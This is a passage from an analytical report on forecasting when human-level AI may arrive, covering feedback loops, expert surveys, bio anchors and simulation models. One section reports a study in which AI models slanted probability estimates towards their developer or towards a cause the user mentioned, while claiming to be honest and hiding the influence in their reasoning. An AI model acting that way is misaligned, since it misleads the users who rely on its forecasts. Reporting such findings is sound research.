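If AI finds ideas that make better AI, the better AI may find further ideas. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that this loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive AI figures translate into much smaller gains, and that each step takes more resources than the last because ideas get harder to find. Better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace.

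Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the total improvement is 1/(1 − *r*) times the original. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Naam's estimate puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so this feedback would add only 11 to 25 per cent to the progress made by people and compute.

Naam's argument, published in September, relied partly on there being no visible acceleration. METR's report has since made that step out of date, but it doesn't refute the rest of the argument, because a feedback loop can double the pace of progress once and then fade. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted the details.

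MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic about the loop in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They accept that it could fizzle out. In their example, AI researchers build successors that perform twice as well, but those successors achieve only a 1.5-fold improvement in the next generation. If each later gain were half the one before (25 per cent, then 12.5 and so on), performance would level off at about 4.8 times the starting point. Progress can keep accelerating only if doubling research effort at least doubles software performance. Past data suggest that it often does, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

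Naam disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse about the size of *r*, and there is little direct data on it. The time each round takes also matters. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't shoot up towards infinity unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a large model takes months, so early rounds would be slow.

However, the new-research scenario only needs enough extra research to find a particular idea, not a runaway loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could supply this research even after scaling slows. In their conservative case, training runs stop growing and no runaway loop starts. But each year, more efficient methods still let the same hardware do 2.5 times as much, and the hardware available for running models doubles. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade.

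They estimate that 100 times the effort would speed research up only about 30-fold, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Later advances also take more effort than earlier ones, which would slow progress further. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that more effort will be wasted as developers add agents, which fits the diminishing returns in tests of parallel agents.

A bigger problem is that their decade begins only once AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research involves. Such systems would already be close to human level, so the calculation is more informative about what happens after human-level AI than about how to reach it. To apply it earlier, a forecaster has to assume that many copies of a weaker researcher can make up for poor judgement. But if the copies all drop good ideas after the same small experiment, running ten million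 times as many of them won't recover those ideas.

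## What researchers say when asked

Forecasters can also ask people who build or study AI which route they expect to work. Three surveys have included similar questions, but none offers the three routes as separate answers.

### Three surveys about the route

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts to name the "research approaches that might contribute the most" to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked, including these:

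| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% |
| Other methods, "currently completely unknown" | 32.5% |
| Other methods, "currently known to at least one investigator" | 23.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Neural networks, hardware and datasets are the main ingredients of scaling, and the two kinds of "other methods" look like known techniques and new research. But the percentages can't serve as probabilities for the scenarios. Across all 17 options they add up to about 474, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. A tick meant only that an approach might contribute, not that it would be enough or that no other approach would work. Some answers were also careless. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only seven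 said that the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50 per cent.

"Currently" in these answers refers to the time of the survey. The transformer, published in 2017, was completely unknown when Müller and Bostrom sent out their questions. If human-level AI develops from today's language models, the one-third of respondents who chose unknown methods were right.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report published in March 2025. Of these, 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

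This question is only about *s*, the probability that scaling alone will suffice. Two people could both answer "very unlikely" even if one expects a published technique to close the remaining gaps within five years and the other thinks nobody has a workable idea. The question also gave no date. That matters less for *s*, since anyone who thinks scaling is unlikely ever to be enough must think it at least as unlikely to be enough by 2040. But without a date or a question about known techniques, the survey provides no estimate of *k* or *a*.

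Even for *s*, 76 per cent is the share of people who were doubtful, not a probability. If the doubters meant a 15 per cent chance on average and everyone else meant 60 per cent, the average across both groups would be 26 per cent. If the two groups meant 5 and 50 per cent, it would be 16 per cent.

Press reports made the question sound narrower than it was. Fortune (2025) used the result to support Yann LeCun's claim that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) won't lead to human-level AI, but AAAI had asked about all current approaches. Someone who had given up on language models but had hopes for larger versions of other existing systems could have rejected the statement, so doubt about language models alone may have been even more common.

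AAAI also asked what share of an AI system's methods would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, for it to reason at a human level. Of those who answered, 61.8 per cent said at least half. Symbolic methods are decades old, so this answer fits the known-technique scenario. However, respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and of the just over 55 per cent who chose reasoning, 79 per cent said it was relevant to their own research. The proofs of 2026 have since made the majority's answer less plausible, because language models did much of the reasoning and the symbolic part was mainly a program that checked the result.

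The newest of the three surveys matches the scenarios most closely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that between 1 and 9 October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its original training. Of the respondents, 52.4 per cent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent said current methods are enough and 26.2 per cent said they might be. Even for a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the first figure would be about 10 points either way.

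A "fundamental breakthrough" roughly matches the new-research scenario, but the answer options left no clear place for known techniques. Respondents who expect a published but untested method to be decisive might count it as a current method, or count getting it to work as a breakthrough. The fall from AAAI's 76 per cent to 52 therefore doesn't show how many researchers favour known techniques. It also doesn't show that researchers changed their minds, because the surveys reached different people and asked different questions.

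The Cybernews answers show that someone can think AGI needs a new idea and still expect it soon. The percentages imply that 68 people said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, and that 54 said it needs a breakthrough.

At least 19 of the 103 must therefore have said both. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon, since it would be odd to call one necessary for something that already exists. Some answers also seem confused, because 23 people said AGI exists but only 20 said current methods are enough.

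### How wording changes the dates

Other surveys ask when human-level AI will arrive by any route, which bears on *a*. In the AI Impacts surveys, Katja Grace and others used two descriptions of nearly the same event. One was the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other was the point when every occupation is fully automatable. Sarma and colleagues and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) give the median years by which respondents expected a 50 per cent chance:

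| Year of answers | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the one for tasks, let alone by half a century. Sarma and colleagues say that the occupation question also requires economic deployment, but Portfolio describes it as being about when machines *could* automate every occupation. According to Portfolio, the researchers are unsure why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of a task as something short and well defined, but of an occupation as everything a surgeon or a head teacher has to deal with.

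A forecaster who relies on the task question would put *a* for 2040 a little below 50 per cent, and one who relies on the occupation question would put it much lower. Sarma and colleagues add that changing the framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from the institute's standing panel of experts in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent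 chance by 2039.

The 2050 date applies only to the 80 per cent of cases in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the medians gives a 20 per cent chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), and the overall chance reaches 50 per cent only around 2057. That is about 15 years later than the AI Impacts respondents' date for machines that can do *every* task more cheaply than people, which sounds harder to achieve than AGI. Different samples probably explain some of the gap, but it is another reason not to treat any of these dates as precise.

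### A panel predicting its own votes

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first survey, in which 339 experts estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. On average, the experts gave this scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow one 28 per cent, which leaves 49 per cent for the moderate one.

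However, the experts were asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, so their answers are not probabilities of the scenarios. One expert might see a 23 per cent chance of progress so rapid that everyone will choose the rapid scenario, and no chance that anyone will choose it otherwise. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. Both would answer 23 per cent, although the second sees no chance of rapid progress.

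The writer titotal helped persuade the Forecasting Research Institute that this was an error. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and its announcement, and titotal then published an explanation. The corrected result is that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. A forecaster can't use that figure as a probability of near-human-level AI by 2030. But asking about votes lets the institute score the answers in 2030 without deciding for itself how fast progress was.

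Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and some household robots can make coffee. Panellists who expected less could still choose it as the best match, but calling so much progress "slow" may have raised their expectations. A member of the research team replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived, so people evidently read the description very differently.

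### Who answers and what they stand to gain

The latest AI Impacts survey sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Of the 2,052 people who responded, the analysis covers 1,580. Portfolio notes that the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, which now publish less in those venues. These staff know the most about unreleased systems. The answers date from December 2024, although the results came out only in September 2026.

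Müller and Bostrom's sample leaned the other way, towards people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford. Their response rate was 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among members of a Greek AI association, and they supplied 72 of the 170 replies. In the conference group, 46 per cent thought that copying a whole brain in software might contribute most to human-level AI, but none of the highly cited researchers did.

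Murphy and colleagues, by contrast, found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, and few of these differences were statistically significant. But their panel expected much slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies, who mostly predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

Those company heads have money at stake. Fortune points out that their predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware and energy. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of that hardware, announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor OpenAI's Greg Brockman defined AGI or gave a test for it.

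Sceptics of scaling have interests too. LeCun's and Ilya Sutskever's companies are both looking for alternatives to scaling today's methods, and part of their pitch to investors is that scaling isn't enough. University researchers can't afford to train leading models, so they can contribute more if progress depends on ideas than if it depends on budgets, which could have raised AAAI's 76 per cent figure. Having an interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, and beliefs can also affect where people work, since those who believe in scaling tend to join companies that pursue it.

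### What Hassabis's forecasts show

Demis Hassabis's views are unusually informative because he sees unreleased systems and has commented on both the route to human-level AI and its date, though one person's forecast is weaker evidence than a good survey. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a blog post that collects researchers' views on whether AGI needs new ideas, quotes him as saying that "50% of our effort is on scaling", with the other half going to innovation.

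This division of effort doesn't mean that he gives scaling a 50 per cent chance of being enough. A company that was nearly sure scaling would be enough might still put half its effort into new methods, because they could make the same result much cheaper. A company that gave scaling only a 20 per cent chance might also put half its effort into it, because larger models bring in revenue now. The same post quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that "it's hard to know what we need".

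Hassabis has quickly shortened his forecast for AGI. In January 2026 he expected it in five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036. Later he said three to five years, and in October he told Mint two to three, or roughly late 2028 to late 2029. He said he was "updating nearer and nearer," but his definition of AGI stayed the same.

Forecasters who expect their next revision to bring the date closer should bring it closer now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the forecasters have been reacting too slowly to the evidence, although it can also happen by chance. The median date in the AI Impacts surveys for machines that can do every task has also moved closer, from 45 years away (2061) in the 2016 survey to 18 years away by the end of 2024.

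Hassabis's nearer date doesn't show which route he expects. He may have become more confident in scaling, which would raise *s*. Or he may still think one or two big innovations are necessary, as he did in January, but expect them sooner, which would raise *k* or *a* without changing *s*.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can fully score forecasts of human-level AI until it arrives, but some early deadlines have passed. Müller and Bostrom cite a 1972 poll by the AI researcher Donald Michie of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of these, 17 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence in 20 years, and they were clearly wrong.

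Later experts were often more pessimistic. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent of those who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years. In the Cybernews survey 20 years later, only 3.9 per cent thought AGI was impossible.

Experts' recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30 per cent. AI did so in 2026. In April and May 2026 the panel also predicted the length of software tasks that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the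 survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

These misses are a reason to expect faster progress on maths and programming than the panel predicts. They are weaker evidence about progress on work whose results are harder to check.

Prominent individuals also have mixed records. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". As of December 2026, released models still don't learn on the job, but "could" makes his statement almost impossible to refute. According to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Chollet called language models a dead end on the way to AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on the latest of Chollet's tests when it could keep its reasoning. He may still be right about AGI, but his tests no longer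 provide much support for that view.

### Asking language models

A forecaster could also ask a language model for these probabilities. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether the answers depend on a detail of the prompt that should be irrelevant. They showed models a post by Gary Marcus arguing that language models are not the route to AGI, and asked how likely it was that *any* company would reach AGI with language models. The versions differed only in which of six AI companies the post tagged at the end.

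Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the post tagged Anthropic, their developer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave lower probabilities when it tagged Google, and GPT models showed no bias. The models' written reasoning mostly didn't mention any influence, so reading it usually wouldn't have warned a user.

Betley and colleagues estimate how many answers were biased by comparing them with the median answer for other companies. By definition, about half of the answers for those companies are above the median. If, to take an invented figure, 60 per cent of answers were above it when the post tagged the model's own developer, the biased share would be (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 20 per cent. The biases were often small, and the tests were developed mainly on Claude models, so the study isn't a fair ranking of developers.

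In another of their tests, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, after the user had mentioned that a high (or low) answer would send money to a good cause. Without bias, half of the answers would favour the cause. About 90 per cent did for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 58 per cent for GPT-5.6. Claude models often adjusted one assumption after another until the total favoured the cause, while stating that the estimate was honest. The same could happen when someone asks a model to forecast human-level AI, because the forecast has as many assumptions to adjust and nobody can check the total.

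Leaving company names out of the question and comparing models from several developers would remove some of the bias, but not any bias that all the models share, such as a tendency to overrate language models in general. The test with the tagged companies couldn't detect a shared bias either. Models have also learned from text that discusses expert surveys and company leaders' predictions. When a model gives a probability close to the surveys' figures, it may only be repeating them, so a forecaster shouldn't count the agreement as independent support.

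## What forecasting models assume

A forecasting model shows how the forecaster reached a date for human-level AI, which a survey answer rarely does. Readers can check each assumption, change it and see how far the date moves. They can also see how the forecaster handled the possibility that present methods lack something essential. Some forecasters assign that possibility a probability, while others assume that continued progress will provide whatever is missing.

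### Biological anchors

Older forecasts compared computers with the brain. Ray Kurzweil and others expected human-level AI once a machine as powerful as a brain became cheap, which they predicted would happen sometime between 2010 and 2030. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, told Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021) that they had underestimated the computation needed. A computer powerful enough to run a mind still needs the right program, and finding that program takes far more computation than running it.

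*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the cost of that search. Cotra defines TAI, or transformative AI, as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. She thinks a model could do this even if it were somewhat less capable than a person overall.

Her main calculation starts with the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each fires about once a second. Counting one to ten operations per firing gives about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Engineers usually do worse than evolution, so Cotra allows ten times as much for an artificial model. A neural network of the 2020 kind running at that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. The cost of training it is

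training compute = *F* × *H* × *n*

- *F* is the number of operations per second, about 10¹⁶.
- *H* is the effective horizon length, or how many seconds a model must act before its developers can tell whether a change to it helped. For finishing a sentence this might be seconds, and for running a business it might be years.
- *n* is the number of training examples, which Cotra estimates from the number of weights.

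With one example per weight (a round number for illustration), a horizon of one second requires 3 × 10³⁰ operations, an hour 10³⁴ and a year 10³⁸. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided it into three ranges and added three other comparisons. The probability weights below are hers, and the medians come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

| Anchor | Basis | Median operations | Weight |
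|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | One second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
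| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* quotes a review in which David Roodman objected that these frameworks contradict one another. This contradiction isn't a flaw if each weight is the probability that one framework is right, just as a doctor can assign probabilities to several incompatible diagnoses.

The last row is the part of the model closest to the new-research scenario. Cotra gave it a low probability because the evolution anchor allows for so much computation. She estimated that training AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays a complex video game, took less computation than one second of evolution. She thought 25 per cent would also be defensible, but not 50. She assumed that if none of the anchors is enough, transformative AI won't arrive this century. Her figures therefore exclude the possibility that a new idea will succeed this century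 where the methods of 2020 would have failed even with as much computation as evolution.

In the other 90 per cent of cases, the date depends on when someone can afford the training run. Cotra projected falling chip prices and rising budgets, and assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit. According to Epoch AI, these assumptions gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. If the last row had a weight of 25 per cent instead of 10, and the others shrank in proportion, the chances would fall to about 7, 39 and 65 per cent.

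The 90 per cent is the chance that the methods of 2020 would be enough with some amount of compute, perhaps far more than anyone could buy, so it isn't an estimate of *s*. The allowance for better algorithms then reduces the compute needed, but it doesn't distinguish published techniques from new ideas.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be her biggest error. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective in Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten, compares her assumptions with later data. She had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms improved threefold a year rather than 1.3-fold. She had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image recognition, and had warned that she had researched this part of the model least. In 2023 Tom Davidson added feedback from AI research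 to her model and got a median of 2043. With the corrected growth rates, his version gives a median of 2030.

In a rough calculation, the assumed growth rate of effective compute changes the forecast by ten years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 10²³ operations in 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from that level, it reaches the medium-horizon anchor in 2041. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches the anchor in 2031, provided that there is enough money and electricity to sustain the faster growth until then. The slower rate happens to match the past growth of compute alone, so the ten-year difference roughly measures what better techniques contribute. Some of that contribution may come from scale, since the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

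Eliezer Yudkowsky also objected to Cotra's method, because he expected researchers to find a new paradigm before the 2050s if existing methods were going to take that long. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had not assumed any particular way of developing transformative AI. But her headline probabilities leave out the possibility of a new paradigm. If a new idea has a 30 per cent chance of producing transformative AI by 2050 in the 53 per cent of cases where her model doesn't, the total rises from 47 to 63 per cent. As Astral Codex Ten points out, Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, although so far forecast dates have moved closer because deep learning improved quickly, not because anyone replaced it.

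### Benchmarks and gaps

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from tests of AI systems instead of from brains. In the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, a forecaster chooses a test that resembles the work in question and estimates when AI will reach the top score. The forecaster then lists the differences between getting a top score and doing the real job, and estimates how long AI will take to overcome each one. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, used a version of this method, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

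An early statement of the argument used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The target was AI that makes algorithms improve five times as fast. The forecaster gave AI an even chance of reaching the top of the benchmark by the end of 2025, which would leave four main gaps:

- projects that take people much longer;
- tasks with slower or vaguer feedback;
- large bodies of existing code;
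- working faster and more cheaply than people.

The forecaster found it quite plausible that AI would close every gap, including any nobody had thought of, by the end of 2028, and that human-level AI would follow perhaps a year later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that closing the four gaps takes 12, 9, 6 and 3 months. Developers need 30 months to close them one after another, or 12 if they work on all four at once. Both estimates assume that progress at the present pace will eventually close every gap. A forecaster can't estimate a time this way for a gap that needs an idea nobody has had. If each of the four has an independent 10 per cent chance of being such a gap, the schedule applies in 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of cases. In the rest, the date depends on how long researchers take to find the missing idea or ideas.

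One critic also doubted the estimates of how long the gaps would take to close. Developers improve models fastest on what they can measure, and the gaps are what the benchmark doesn't measure, so progress on benchmarks probably exaggerates how fast the gaps will close. The critic used a coding model that would have beaten the critic in a programming contest but couldn't do the critic's job for a day. It seemed to lack judgement about what mattered in a messy situation. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment supports this objection, because its agents were good engineers but poor judges of research ideas.

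Another critic argued that AI might need a new paradigm before it can invent one. AI might soon automate routine research, such as making training code run faster, and still lack that ability. If human-level AI needs a new paradigm, a benchmark of routine research measures the wrong skill. A defender replied that the published literature is full of neglected ideas for automated researchers to test, which assumes the known-technique scenario. The forecaster who made the original argument said it required no view about paradigms, but conceded that it is weaker if most important progress comes from new paradigms.

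### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that simulates AI progress in three stages. The first ends with an *automated coder*, an AI system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI develops *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself further. The model's milestone closest to human-level AI is a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters acknowledge that their conversion of research ability into general ability is very rough.

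The main inputs are a leading company's compute, its human researchers and the compute it has for experiments. In the original version, users also chose the METR time horizon that an automated coder would need. The simulation combines these inputs into effective compute, which rises when developers buy more chips or find better methods.

The model also includes the feedback loop between better AI and faster research, with diminishing returns. If only research taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last under the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. In 38 per cent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

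The *AI 2027* model left out diminishing returns and overestimated how much partly automated research would help. Correcting these errors moved the forecast date for full coding automation about two years later. Other changes, including slower projected growth in compute and staff, added about three more years. Better modelling changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence did.

Their views soon moved the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for expert-level AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. After new METR results, they estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the time horizon required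 for an automated coder, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

AI Futures Project's next update moved the dates only slightly closer. It added two alternatives to the time horizon: the leading AI company's revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a programmer. In a simple version of the uplift forecast, Kokotajlo estimates that AI already doubles a programmer's speed, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months.

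But the starting value is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast, and with that starting value the same calculation gives 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, based on a METR study, is an uplift of 1.04, which gives 44 months.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But the methods are not independent, because all three reflect the same recent boom in coding agents. The forecasters also acknowledge that they might have unconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views. Their dates now assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows, so anyone estimating *a* must separately account for regulation and other deliberate delays.

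In AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo wrote that he wouldn't be very surprised if researchers had made only a small part of the progress needed for AI to match humans at continual learning or at learning from less data. But he thought much larger versions of current systems might automate AI research without reaching human level at either, for example by frequently updating their weights and pooling the experience of many copies. He expected the missing paradigm shifts to follow soon after research sped up.

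This makes the new-research scenario a short delay on the way to human-level AI. That may be right, but it depends on whether systems that automate coding can also find new ideas, which the agents tested on original AI research in 2026 couldn't do. The model has no setting for an idea that takes decades to find. Kokotajlo considered including a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the trend, but the model doesn't have one. The forecasters instead allow for long delays when they adjust the model's results. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6 per cent chance of no AGI by 2050, and Lifland moved the date by which he was 90 per cent confident of an automated coder from 2062 to 2085.

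The model doesn't provide *s* either. In most simulations, better software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI, and the software variable covers everything from minor tuning to new paradigms. To estimate *s*, a user would have to stop software progress in the model in December 2026 and see how much further progress compute alone produces.

### Ten conditions and a 0.4 per cent chance

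Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached a very different answer in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. Sanders worked at OpenAI and Allyn-Feuer at the drug company GSK. They entered their essay in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 per cent. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones hold.

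| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% |
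| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4 per cent, in large part because the forecast's definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and to be in use on a large scale. Human-level AI as defined here doesn't require robots, a low price or mass production. Without those three conditions, the product is 9 per cent. The second condition may not be necessary either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included it because many skills take people years of practice, and a system invented in 2038 that learned at that pace would have little time to learn every job by 2043. Without that condition as well, the product is 23 per cent.

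The first condition groups the three scenarios together, because the algorithms could be those of 2023 at a larger scale, a combination of published techniques or something new. The remaining 40 per cent is the chance that none of these arrives in time.

Readers of the essay questioned what "having the algorithms" means. More compute can often make up for a worse algorithm, so a method that fails with one amount of compute might succeed with more. One reader estimated that with 10⁵⁰ operations, an impossibly large amount, the methods of 2023 would have about an 80 per cent chance of producing AGI and those of 2013 a 50 per cent chance. Sanders replied that the condition means algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic time and compute. Requiring realistic compute makes this first condition overlap with the third, which is about running costs, so a forecaster can easily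 count the same difficulty twice.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had allowed for overlap by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. They expected chip production to grow much faster in a world close to AGI, for example, and had raised their estimate accordingly. This is the correct way to calculate the chance that all ten conditions hold:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

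The essay's method doesn't work if AGI can arrive even when one of the conditions fails. A very efficient algorithm could make up for a chip shortage, and AI that automates research could design better robots. One critic compared the method to estimating whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average by asking whether all five will be. If the quantities are independent and each follows a bell curve, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent, but the chance that their sum is above average is 50 per cent. The essay's list also has separate entries for events that could delay AGI but none for events that could speed it up, such as a war that leads governments to fund AI research.

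The cost estimate already looks too pessimistic for some work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. This assumption was a large part of why they gave cheap AGI only a 16 per cent chance. Jarred Sumner's figures for translating Bun imply that Claude cost about $27.50 for each hour of engineers' work it replaced, assuming an engineer works 2,000 hours a year, although that job was unusually easy to check.

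### How splitting a condition lowers the total

Long lists of conditions also amplify small errors. Suppose the true chance that researchers invent the algorithms is 60 per cent, and a forecaster splits this condition into several equally likely steps. The table shows the correct conditional probability for each step, and the overall probability if the forecaster sets each step 5 percentage points too low.

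| Number of steps | Correct probability of each | Total if each is 5 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 77% | 53% |
| 4 | 88% | 47% |
| 10 | 95% | 35% |

The technology is the same in every row. In practice, the estimates for each step tend to err in the same direction, too low, because it feels reckless to give an uninvented technology a 95 per cent chance ten times in a row, and because it is hard to imagine a world in which the first nine steps have already succeeded. If researchers have solved continual learning, learning from few examples and long-term planning, they probably have excellent tools and enormous budgets, so the next step should get a much higher probability than it would today.

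A forecaster who lists alternative routes can overestimate the chance that at least one works by treating them as independent. If three possible new paradigms each have a 30 per cent chance and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). But if all three depend on the same unproven assumption about how machines can learn, the true figure could be as low as 30 per cent.

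## How to form the probabilities

No trend, survey or model measures the four cases separately, so a forecaster has to build their probabilities from smaller judgements:

1. Fix the definition of human-level AI, the freeze date and the horizon.
2. Estimate the chance that scaling the present recipe will be enough by the horizon.
3. Suppose that scaling falls short, and estimate the chance that known techniques will be enough.
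4. Suppose that known techniques fall short too, and estimate the chance that new research will succeed in time.
5. Give whatever is left to the case in which nothing sufficient arrives by then.

Each estimate divides up only what the earlier ones left over, so the four results always add up to 100 per cent.

### A worked example

This example uses the same definition as the rest of the report, a freeze date of 1 December 2026 and a horizon at the end of 2035, nine years away. The inputs below only illustrate the method.

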